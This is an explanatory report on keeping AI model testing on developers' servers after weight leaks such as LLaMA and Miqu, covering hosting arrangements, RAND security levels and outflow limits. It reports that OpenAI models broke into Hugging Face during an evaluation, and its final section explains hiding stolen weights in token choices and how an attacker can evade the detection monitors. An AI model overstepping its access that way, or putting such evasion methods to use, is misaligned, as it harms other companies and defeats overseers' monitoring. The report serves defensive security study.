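# Keeping AI model testing on the developer's own servers after a weight leak

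## Where a model runs during a customer's test, and who holds the weights

Companies that develop large AI models often let a few early-access customers try a new model before its general release. A bank, for example, might want to know whether the model can find faults in its payment software. The developer can either send the bank a copy of the model to run on the bank's own machines, or keep the model on servers the developer controls and let the bank send it questions over the internet. The bank's copy can spread further than either side intended. After such a leak, a developer may decide to let customers test its models only on its own servers. How much that decision helps depends first on what a copy of a model is and how easily it can be moved.

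### What a copy consists of

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the program gives useful answers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the weights as the billions of numerical parameters that represent a model's knowledge. Running the finished model is called inference. The program turns the customer's text into numbers, uses the weights to calculate the next token (roughly a short word or part of one), then repeats this for the token after it. The program is mostly standard, and the weights are the expensive part. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that whoever has the weights can run the model on their own servers instead of using the maker's cloud.

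The size of a model's weight file in bytes is the number of weights times the bits used for each, divided by eight. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, a common format, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which reduces accuracy somewhat. At 4 bits, the same model takes up 35 GB and fits on a cheap memory stick. Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in 2024 through an early-access customer, was a quantised copy of roughly this kind.

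Much larger models are still portable. In October 2026 Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, about 1.05 trillion in all. The table compares the 70-billion-weight example with three file sizes for Large 4 given by the Polish technology site Spider's Web in *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). The transfer times are calculated from the file sizes for a connection of one gigabit per second.

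| Model | Bits per weight | File size | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | 16 | 140 GB | 19 minutes |
| 70 billion weights | 4 | 35 GB | 5 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4 | 8 | about 1.05 TB | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4 (nominal) | about 610 GB | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2 (nominal) | about 298 GB | 40 minutes |

(The 4-bit file is bigger than the 525 GB that the formula gives, because formats of this kind also store scaling factors and usually leave some layers at higher precision.)

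Running the file is harder than copying it, since the weights have to fit into a machine's working memory, but quantisation helps here too. Mistral's previous large model, with 675 billion weights, needs several linked machines at 16 bits but only one at 8 or 4 bits, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral asks for four data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) to run the 4-bit version of Large 4. According to Spider's Web, staff of Hugging Face, the best-known public library of models, got Large 4 running on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory, at about 15 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. That must have been one of the more heavily compressed versions, though, and Lautier points out that there is no public measurement of what such compression loses.

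Compressing a model takes skill and a large machine, but only one person has to do it. For example, Unsloth, a third party, made *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, a quantised copy of Large 4 that a user who has installed a free program can download and start with one command. Unsloth had permission to do this, but a leaked file would work the same way.

### One test under four arrangements

Large 4 is a useful running example because customers could access it in every relevant way within a few weeks. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported on 6 October that Mistral planned a public preview through its own service, roughly three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities, and then publication of the weights. The bank from the opening example might want to try the model on its payment software.

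If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the bank gets hosted access. It receives a key, a string of characters that identifies it, and its software sends the key with some source code and an instruction. The servers check the key, usually screen the request for forbidden uses, run the inference, perhaps screen the answer, and send back text. The bank has black-box access, meaning that it sees only what goes in and what comes out. The developer can log all of this and can end the test by cancelling the key. It can also replace the model from one day to the next, as Mistral did. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that early testers asked for more control over how long the model thinks. The company added two shorter modes, and three more weeks of training raised the model's score on a test of programming work from 28%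 to 41%. If Mistral had handed out copies on 6 October, its testers would still have the older version.

The bank may prefer to get the model through a cloud company it already pays. Microsoft was the first cloud company to offer Large 4, according to Lautier. A reseller can run its own copy of the weights or forward each request to the developer, and the difference matters, though the customer may not notice it. HD Moore, of the US security firm Dragos, tested the difference by sending AI services nearly two million requests that contained secret web links and login details, then watching for anyone who tried to use them. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that one pattern of opened links appeared only when resellers forwarded requests to the Chinese developer MiniMax, and not when other companies ran MiniMax's models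 themselves. MiniMax answered that its security system had collected the links and opened some of them to check for threats, but that it had stopped doing so and did not keep full conversations. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* relays Moore's finding that some intermediaries logged prompts and that at least three hosting companies showed signs of a break-in.

A thief could also steal the weights from a reseller that runs its own copy. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, had two intrusions in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the first reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. This falls short of a finished model leaking, but the intruders could reach model files.

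With self-hosting, the bank downloads the weights, checks that the file matches what the developer sent, and loads it onto hardware it controls, either in its own building or rented through its own cloud account. Source code and prompts need never leave the bank, which is the main reason some customers choose this arrangement. Mistral quotes the consultancy Booz Allen on clients with strict rules about where their data may be stored. The bank also gets white-box access, so it can study the weights and the calculations between input and output, and it can retrain the model. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports Mistral's warning that the safeguards on its own service do not come with the download, so whoever runs the model has to build their own. When the test ends, the developer can ask the bank to delete the file, but it ordinarily has no way to check that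 the bank has done so unless the copy was sealed with confidential computing, which runs the model in a protected area of the chip that should shut out even the machine's operator.

Public download removes the developer from the test. The bank can download an open-weight model from a site such as Hugging Face without anyone's approval, and Large 4 has been available this way since 29 October. A licence still applies, and news.at notes that users may retrain Large 4 and use it commercially but need a separate agreement to sell access to it as a service. Mistral can sue a user who breaks the licence but cannot switch off their copy. The Geek's *Mistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами* reports that Mistral promotes the lack of any central way to cut off access as a selling point. This also means that nobody can cut off users who remove the safeguards. Help Net Security's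 *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises a joint warning by Microsoft and NVIDIA that retraining, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections while its performance on tasks stays intact. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under "abliterated", the usual word for a model whose refusals someone has removed.

The next table shows what each party can technically do. Contracts often allow less. For example, a cloud company's terms may bar its staff from reading prompts that pass through its machines.

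| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can read the prompts | Who can change or withdraw the model | Who can inspect its internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Developer | Customer, developer | Developer, at any time | Developer |
| Cloud reseller that forwards requests | Developer | Customer, reseller, developer | Developer; the reseller can stop offering it | Developer |
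| Cloud reseller that runs its own copy | Developer, reseller | Customer, reseller | Reseller; the developer through its contract with the reseller | Developer, reseller |
| Customer's own hardware (self-hosting) | Developer, customer | Customer | Customer; the developer can only demand deletion | Developer, customer |
| Public download | Anyone | Whoever runs the copy | Each holder, for its own copy; nobody for all copies | Anyone |

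Self-hosting gives the model's weights to fewer parties than a public download does, but each holder can do nearly the same things with them. A single careless or dishonest recipient can therefore make a privately tested model public.

### Weight leaks, access leaks and the reach of tools

News reports use "leak" for several different events. In a weight leak, unauthorised people obtain a copy of the weights. In an access leak, unauthorised people query the model without obtaining the weights.

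Anthropic had an access leak in 2026 involving its restricted model Claude Mythos. The Decoder reports that members of a private chat group got in on the day of the announcement, using the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. They built simple websites with the model, and Anthropic found no sign that they had got beyond the contractor's environment. An intrusion like this can do harm while it lasts, but the developer can end it by cancelling the credentials, which leaves the intruders with only the text they saved. The developer can't cut off access this way after a weight leak.

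An earlier leak involved documents about the same model. In March 2026 a misconfigured website exposed nearly 3,000 internal Anthropic documents, including draft announcements of Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The company confirmed that "early access customers" were trying the model at the time (Fortune, 2026). Nobody could use the leaked documents to run or query the model.

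Keeping a model's weights on the developer's own servers does not limit where the model's actions take effect. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it act on other computers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in July 2026 that its models had caused a break-in at Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. OpenAI was running the test, but the damaged servers belonged to another company.

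### The rule, stated exactly

After a weight leak, the developer lets customers test its models only through hosted access and gives no recipient a copy of the weights. This restriction applies to future tests and does nothing about the copy that has already leaked. "Recipient" means any outside party, so the developer can't give the weights to an auditor either, unless it writes in an exception.

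The sentence leaves open how long the restriction lasts. It could apply only to tests before release, after which the developer may sell copies or publish the weights, or it could apply permanently to all use. A permanent restriction makes the model closed-weight, as Claude is.

The shorter version needs a definition of "release", and a developer that means to publish its weights eventually would do better to tie the rule to the date the weights are published. LMSYS, a group that runs public comparisons of models, treats a model as unreleased if its weights are not open and no public service offers it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Under that definition, Large 4 was released when its public preview opened on 6 October, more than three weeks before anyone could download it. A pre-release rule would then have lapsed that day, and Mistral could have sent out copies while it was still training the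 model.

The other open point is whose servers count. The strict variant allows only machines that the developer owns. A looser one adds clouds that the developer has approved, which covers two cases. In the first, the developer rents machines and runs them itself, so it keeps control but also depends on the provider's security. The second Fireworks intrusion, on 24 October, came through an outside cloud provider that housed the company's machines, Claims Journal reports. In the second case, the developer lets a reseller offer the model. A reseller that only forwards requests doesn't hold the weights, but one that runs its own copy does, and approving it makes an exception to the rule, however carefully the developer has vetted it.

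No developer seems to have publicly announced exactly this rule in response to a weight leak, though its parts exist separately. Mistral's three weeks of hosted testing come close to the pre-release variant. So does the plan in Anthropic's leaked drafts, which The Decoder describes as starting with a small group of early-access customers and gradually widening access through Anthropic's own service. But the stated reasons were different. Mistral called its three weeks a testing period, and Anthropic's drafts cited the model's ability to find and exploit security holes.

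## Leaks that began with a copy given to someone else

The best evidence for keeping weights away from customers comes from two leaks of copies that the developers had sent out themselves. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later anyone could download them. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers posted a model that Mistral had supplied for early use. If both companies had offered only hosted access, the leakers would have had no file to post. But neither company seems to have announced such a restriction afterwards, and Meta was publishing weights for everyone within five months of its leak.

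### LLaMA, 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explains that few researchers could get full access to a large model, which made it hard to study why such models produce biased, toxic or false text. Meta offered researchers copies under a licence that allowed only noncommercial research. People at universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply, and Meta decided case by case.

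The copy got out through 4chan, an anonymous message board. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that a user called "llamanon" posted the smallest and largest models there on Thursday, 2 March. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* gives the date as 3 March. The post was a torrent, a small file that lets people download pieces of a larger one from each other's computers, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Someone then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to "save bandwidth". The proposal included a link to Meta's application form, apparently as a joke about the approval process.

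Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who writes online as shawwn (2023), told The Verge how he got LLaMA. He started downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked, so Presser could download LLaMA from Meta's own servers at 220 megabytes a second. At that speed, all four models (about 236 GB at 16 bits per weight) take 18 minutes. He told everybody about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes putting his own copy on a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and changed his download script to use that copy. He assumed that thousands of people got the models this way.

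Meta could cancel the link as easily as a developer cancels a key in a hosted test, but canceling it made no difference once someone had downloaded the file.

Meta might also have been able to identify the leaker from the link. Presser thought that Meta generated a separate link for each approved person, and he expected it to go through its list until it found the one in the torrent. If he is right, the leaker was traceable only because they carelessly left in the file containing the link. A fingerprint in the weights themselves would remain in every copy. Analytics India Magazine says that the leaked model contained a unique code, which Meta had put there to catch leakers, but it gives no source for this.

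The leaker had labelled the files, so nobody had to work out what they were. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta did not deny the leak. A Meta spokesperson said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported on 8 March that Meta would continue its open research practice.

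To slow the spread, a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's download script on 20 March. GitHub users can copy someone else's project into their own account, and by then there were 403 versions of the project, including the original (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to all of them. Meta sent a similar complaint to Hugging Face, where a staff member, osanseviero, invited both sides to respond in public in *Legal issue(s)*. These notices made the files harder to find, but they couldn't remove the torrent or the copies on people's own machines.

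Meanwhile, users were making the leaked models more useful without Meta's help. The smallest one needed close to 30 GB of graphics memory at first. Within a weekend, according to Analytics India Magazine, people had compressed it enough to run on a single gaming card, and one person had it producing several words a second on a desktop processor. Many early users thought the model was poor. Presser traced the problem to Meta's default settings, which let the model repeat itself endlessly, and published better ones.

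Chris Meserole, who directed an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, thought Meta had ended up with the worst of both approaches. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, he points out that the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who went looking for it. This is a good argument against restrictions that depend on recipients' honesty, because after a leak they restrict only the people who obey the licence. The argument is weaker against hosted access, which doesn't give recipients a file.

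In a letter to Meta dated 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023), US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked how many researchers the company had approved, what had stopped them from passing the model on, and whether the leak had changed its policies. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering researchers an API (a connection for sending requests to a model on someone else's servers) or a restricted environment run by Meta, both forms of hosted access. The senators accepted that the full model allows kinds of research that closed systems make difficult, so they also asked when Meta thinks full access is necessary.

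The senators gave little evidence that the leak had caused harm. They mentioned people using LLaMA to write Tinder profiles, and a Stanford chatbot called Alpaca that its makers took down because it gave false and troubling answers. But Alpaca did not depend on the leak, since VentureBeat names Stanford among the institutions that had received the weights from Meta under the research licence. The senators argued more convincingly that Meta could no longer change the model when people abused it.

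Meta released its next model to the public instead of keeping it on its own servers. A week after the letter, VentureBeat relayed a report by The Information that the company wanted to make the model commercially available. Meta released it as Llama 2 on 18 July, free of charge. Fortune (2023) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's reason, that a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress". Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), dated the same day, sets terms for using, modifying and distributing the model.

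An anonymous commenter on Lemmy, a discussion forum, claims that the leak pushed Meta into openness. That's possible, since a company whose last model is already widely available may see less reason to restrict the next one. But Meta had defended its openness before and immediately after the leak, and Zuckerberg gave a different reason for Llama 2, so the order of events doesn't show whether the leak influenced Meta.

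### Miqu, 2024

Mistral's leak took longer to identify. On about 28 January 2024, a Hugging Face user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded files named miqu-1-70b, and somebody posted a link to them on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat describes the clues that led users to Mistral. The upload specified the same prompt format (the pattern of markers around a user's text) that Mistral used. This was weak evidence, because anyone who retrains a Mistral model can keep its format. The model also scored close to GPT-4, the leading model at the time, on a test called EQ-Bench, and few organisations could have produced a model that good. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized".

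These clues pointed to the developer but did not show how the files had got out. Some users thought Mistral had leaked the model on purpose, which was plausible because the company often released models without an announcement and had first released Mixtral as a torrent. Others suspected a rogue employee or customer.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, responded on X within days. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. He said Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Mistral finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, its first public model.

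Mensch said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", which suggests that it hadn't guarded this one very closely. He didn't name the customer or the employee, mention the contract, or say whether the watermark had helped to identify who leaked it. Users on Hugging Face asked whether the quantisation had removed the watermark, and another user replied that Mistral had sent the copies out already quantised. Nobody from Mistral confirmed this in the discussion.

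The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, in most early tests by users. In some tests it also beat Mistral Medium, which the company had kept closed. The tests were informal, and users may well have been more eager to share flattering results about a mysterious new model. Even so, the leaked model, though old, was apparently close to Mistral's current products.

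Sending out a compressed copy limited the damage only a little. Within days someone had converted the leaked files back to 16 bits per weight. One Hugging Face user pointed out that this does not restore the precision lost in quantisation, and several others begged Mensch for the original files. But another user noted that the converted weights could still be trained further, so people could build new models on them.

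Mensch's response was unusually relaxed. He proposed an edit to the page with the leaked files, titled "Might consider attribution", in effect asking the leaker for credit. The Decoder saw no sign that Mistral planned to have the files removed. Most of the commenters were delighted, and several called it a public-relations triumph. One was angry on Mistral's behalf, arguing that an early-access model might have serious faults that the company hadn't found yet. Leaks of test models differ from leaks of finished ones in this respect. When a tester reports a fault in a hosted model, the developer can fix it for every later user, but a leaked test copy keeps its faults for as long as people use it.

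In his statement, Mensch did not mention any change in how customers would get models. Mistral also did not connect its October 2026 hosted preview of Large 4 to Miqu, so it would be wrong to read that preview as a delayed response to the leak.

### Other cases

Leaks other than LLaMA and Miqu are poorly documented. *AI model protection*, a page by the German security company Edgeless Systems, lists Miqu and a torrent of Meta's Llama 3 as "recently reported leaks". The company says the torrent appeared on 4chan before the official release, but it gives no source and doesn't say who supplied the files. It sells confidential computing, so it has an interest in listing many leaks. Its page warns mainly about hosting companies that might steal the weights they run, but Miqu, its one confirmed example, came from a customer's employee. No hardware maker or hosting partner seems to have publicly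 confirmed that it leaked a finished model's weights.

In June 2023 Stability AI made its image generator SDXL 0.9 available through hosted services, and offered the weights to researchers who applied with an academic email address. The *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* barred these researchers from distributing, publishing or hosting the model, and any breach ended the licence automatically. They also agreed to cover Stability AI's legal costs if a breach led to claims against it. These terms give recipients good reasons to be careful, but a recipient can still run the model after the licence ends. The stakes were low in this case because Stability AI had already announced an open release for mid-July. It released the finished version, SDXL 1.0, on 26 July, so a leaked copy would have been ahead of the public release by about a month at most.

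Whether a company counts as a recipient of a model can be disputed. The video company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, an earlier image model, on Hugging Face, and someone filed a legal complaint. In Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)*, Runway's chief executive denies any breach. He says that one of the model's two main developers worked at Runway and the other at a university in Munich, and that the model had an open licence. By his account nothing leaked, because Runway was one of the model's makers and published its own work. Hosted-only testing would not have prevented the release, because it governs copies sent to outsiders, and a partner that helped build the model has a copy from the start. Companies that develop a model jointly therefore need to agree on publication before training begins.

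The rule also can't stop theft from the machines that run a model. The closest well-documented example is the October 2026 intrusion at Fireworks AI, which reached customers' incomplete models, although Fireworks hosted those models and didn't develop them. NovelAI, which makes an anime image generator, may be a closer example. The Lemmy commenter writes that its weights leaked and ended up in most anime versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but doesn't say whether an intruder or an insider took them. If an intruder copied them from NovelAI's own servers, a ban on sending weights to customers would not have prevented the leak.

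### What so few cases can show

The LLaMA and Miqu leaks show that recipients sometimes leak models, but not how often. Estimating the rate would require knowing how many people had a copy and didn't leak it. Neither Meta nor Mistral has published that number, though the senators asked Meta for it.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have a copy. If each person leaks it with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among *n* people is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, since the model stays private only if nobody leaks it. The figures below are illustrations, because nobody has measured *p*.

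| People with a copy | Chance of a leak if *p* is 0.1% | Chance of a leak if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

On these assumptions, a programme like LLaMA's, open to applicants from around the world, could expect a leak even if almost all of them were honest. A test with one bank and five named engineers would be much less risky. But *n* has to include everyone at each company who can copy the file. Mistral had chosen a few customers, and an employee of one of them leaked Miqu. Assuming that leaks are independent can also overstate the risk. Employees of the same customer share its security, so their leaks would tend to happen together, which for the same *p* makes the chance of at least one leak lower than the table gives.

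A history without leaks is also weak evidence. If a developer has given copies to 20 people and seen no leak, the leak rate could still be fairly high. Even if each person had a 14% chance of leaking, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of them did.

That calculation only covers leaks that the developer hears about. Both known leakers put their files on public forums where enthusiasts would notice them, and both models were good enough to attract attention. A spy or a competitor would keep the weights secret. Somebody could also retrain a stolen model and offer it only as a hosted service, which would leave outsiders with little to examine. Identifying Miqu took a few days, even though its files were public and its name contained a hint. The true number of leaks by recipients may therefore be much higher than the public record shows. The same is true of thefts from developers'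 own servers, so nobody can tell from the record which arrangement loses more models.

Comparing companies doesn't help much either. Vice noted in 2023 that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI kept their newest models behind their own interfaces. Outside researchers had no copies to leak, so the absence of such leaks doesn't show whether the companies' own staff and servers were secure.

No developer seems to have announced a move to hosted-only testing because of a leak, but some may have made one quietly. A company can change its customer contracts in private, and one whose model has just leaked has reason not to publicize it.

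## What the developer gains by keeping the weights

The record of leaks can't show which arrangement loses more models, so the case for hosted access rests mainly on the argument that a developer should suffer fewer leaks if it sends out no copies. How many fewer depends on how well customers would have guarded their copies and how well the developer guards its own. Hosting also lets the developer control how customers use the model, which protects the developer's income as well as the public.

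### Fewer copies to lose

Some holders of a model are more likely to leak it than others, so each holder gets its own leak probability *pᵢ* in place of the single *p* used earlier. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*), where ∏ multiplies the terms for all holders.

Suppose a developer sends copies of the weights to 20 customers, and each customer has a 2% chance of leaking them during the test. (These numbers are again invented.) The chance that at least one customer leaks is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If there is also a 5% chance that somebody steals the developer's own copy, the total rises to about 37%. If the customers instead use the model on the developer's servers, the total is 5%.

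If *R* is the chance that at least one recipient leaks the weights and *d* is the chance that the developer does, the rule lowers the total chance of a leak by *R*(1 − *d*). *R* is multiplied by (1 − *d*) because a recipient's leak adds nothing if the weights also leak from the developer. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Leak risk with 20 recipients | Leak risk with hosting only | Reduction, in percentage points |
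|---|---|---|---|
| Every recipient 2%, developer 5%, all independent | 37% | 5% | 32 |
| Recipients' leaks always happen together | 7% | 5% | 2 |
| One recipient 21%, the other nineteen 1% | 38% | 5% | 33 |
| Developer's own risk 50% | 67% | 50% | 17 |

The second row is the extreme case in which the only danger is a flaw in a program that all 20 customers use to run the model, so an attacker could steal the weights from either all of them or none. Real risks are partly shared, so the benefit is somewhere between 2 and 32 points. If the developer runs the same flawed program, hosting helps even less.

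In the third row, the average recipient is as risky as before, but one customer accounts for much of the risk. Refusing a copy to that customer alone would lower the total risk from 38% to about 22%. This is a much smaller sacrifice than refusing all 20, but the developer has to know which customer it is. Mistral presumably didn't suspect the customer whose employee leaked Miqu.

The last row matters most for a famous laboratory. Such a laboratory stores all its models in one place, so the best-funded thieves will probably target it first. Its risk may rise when it stops sending out copies, because a determined thief can no longer try a customer instead. But with the first row's numbers, the developer's own risk would have to rise from 5% to 37% before the rule made a leak more likely.

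### What a holder has to defend against

The most widely used scale for weight security comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
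|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff can use the weights but not read them directly |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate storage, with hardware limits on outgoing data |
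| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine classes. Thieves can run their own code on a victim's machines, use stolen credentials, break the access control system, or go around it, for instance by finding a less well-guarded copy. They can also attack the AI software itself, eavesdrop on networks, break into buildings, go through suppliers, or bribe or threaten employees and plant their own. Good protection against one class doesn't make up for a gap in another. Some attacks are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a computer.

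A recipient has to defend against all of this separately, with its own staff, suppliers and buildings. Its own employees are the hardest threat to defend against. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so the recipient would need SL3 to protect against a leak like Miqu. At SL3, at most 20 people can make copies of the weights, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. No third-party service has access. RAND counts a customer's own premises among the places where a model may need protection, so it doesn't rule out self-hosting. But a bank has little reason to build these defences for a three-week test.

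### How well developers guard their own copy

Developers publish little about which security level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker makes an informed guess that most leading laboratories are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few may have started on SL4. If this guess is right, many developers can't yet reliably stop their own employees from stealing a model.

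Anthropic has described its defences in more detail than most developers. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers the measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, including more than 100 new security controls. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic aimed to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most of its own staff, but not states that target it specifically or "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

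Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 and RAND's SL3 belong to separate scales, despite their similar names. RAND's SL3 should stop insiders, including those with access, while Anthropic's standard covers only insiders without access. Anthropic's standard is therefore weaker against leaks by people with access, which is the kind of leak that hosted-only testing tries to prevent among customers.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, the top of the scale, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the SL5 Task Force, which is building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers should therefore expect to stop ordinary criminals, but perhaps not a state that badly wants the model.

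### Slowing a theft down

A model's weights take up far more space than the text it produces, so the developer can limit how fast data leaves its servers without cutting off its users. Its customers usually lack this advantage. The table applies several limits to Mistral Large 4. The last two rows use RAND's suggested limits, expressed as a share of the 1.05 TB file.

| Limit on outgoing data | 8-bit file (1.05 TB) | 2-bit file (298 GB) |
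|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 3.4 days |
| 5% of the weights per year (SL4) | 20 years | 5.7 years |
| 1% of the weights per year (SL3) | 100 years | 28 years |

At SL3, the limit applies to staff who run their own programs on the weights. At SL4, hardware enforces it on every connection out of the protected area.

A security team has time to notice and block an unusual flow of data that lasts twelve days, but one that lasts two hours may finish before anyone looks. As the second column shows, the developer shouldn't calculate its limit from the full file, because a thief can compress the weights first. RAND adds that even a quarter of some models may be useful to a thief, and recommends assuming that the part worth stealing is at most a tenth of the full size. On that assumption, a theft under the SL4 limit would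 take two years instead of 20.

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them incredibly useful, with little burden on legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm users. Both sides may be right about different services. A popular chatbot sends out so much text that any workable limit would be too loose to stop a theft. Output from a test with a few customers is much easier to limit. If 20 customers each receive 10 million tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, the servers send out 0.8 GB a day. Even if every byte carried stolen weights, copying the 8-bit file of Large 4 would take about three and a half years.

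Limiting outgoing data from the test servers protects the weights only if they can't be taken from anywhere else. The developer's researchers use the same weights, and there are backups elsewhere. In 2025 Anthropic called its own limits on outgoing data "preliminary". It hoped to tighten them over time until even a thief who had already broken in would find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed. It also thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

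With self-hosting, the developer can't limit how fast the weights can be copied out. The weights are already on the customer's machines, and whoever runs those machines sets that limit.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A hosted model has to send answers to its users, and a thief who controls the server can hide data in those answers. If the words "big" and "large" are almost equally likely to come next, the thief's program can pick "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer then reads the digits from the answers, which look normal to everyone else.

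*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a server's output by running the same prompt on a second server that the developer trusts. A model chooses each token partly at random, but its random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so the second server should produce the same tokens if it uses the same seed. Small rounding differences between chips occasionally change the result when the choice between tokens is close, so the developer must work out which mismatches are caused only by rounding.

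On a model with 30 billion weights, the method reduced the data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, which makes theft at least 200 times slower. The researchers calculate that stealing a 1 TB model from a busy service would take more than 200 days instead of about one. That figure is an extrapolation, because they tested models of 3 to 30 billion weights and Large 4 is 35 times bigger than the largest.

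A delay of 200 days would reduce what the thief gains. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace still holds, by the time the thief has the whole file, a rival could train an equally good model with a little over half the computing power needed 200 days earlier.

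The check has turned out to be harder to use than the first results suggested. Rinberg and colleagues sorted individual tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous ones but left open when to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest policy, an alarm at the first dangerous token. Against a basic attack, this policy raised an alarm on every innocent stream of responses and missed every malicious one. (Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of both papers.)

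Their alternative adds up weak evidence over many responses. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, and after each response it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the response contains a mismatch where the choice was not especially close, and 0 otherwise. The value *q* is a cautious upper estimate of how often innocent responses contain such a mismatch. The monitor sets λ, which works like the size of a bet, from earlier responses only. On innocent traffic the factor averages at most 1, so the score has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. The monitor averages seven such scores, each with its own definition of a close choice, and raises the alarm if the average reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, including 0.5% for errors in estimating *q*, however long the monitor runs.

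This guarantee holds only if later traffic resembles the traffic used to estimate *q*. A customer test could easily break that condition, because testers send unusual prompts and the developer may change the model halfway through, as Mistral did. The developer would then have to recalibrate.

The new monitor caught the basic attack in every simulated stream, typically after 6 to 14 responses, and never raised a false alarm. A cleverer attacker who knows the seed can make the mismatches look like rounding errors by hiding data only where the choice between tokens is very close. The results against this attacker depended on the model. On one model with 30 billion weights, the monitor caught nothing within 250 responses, even when the attacker sent 0.03 bits per token.

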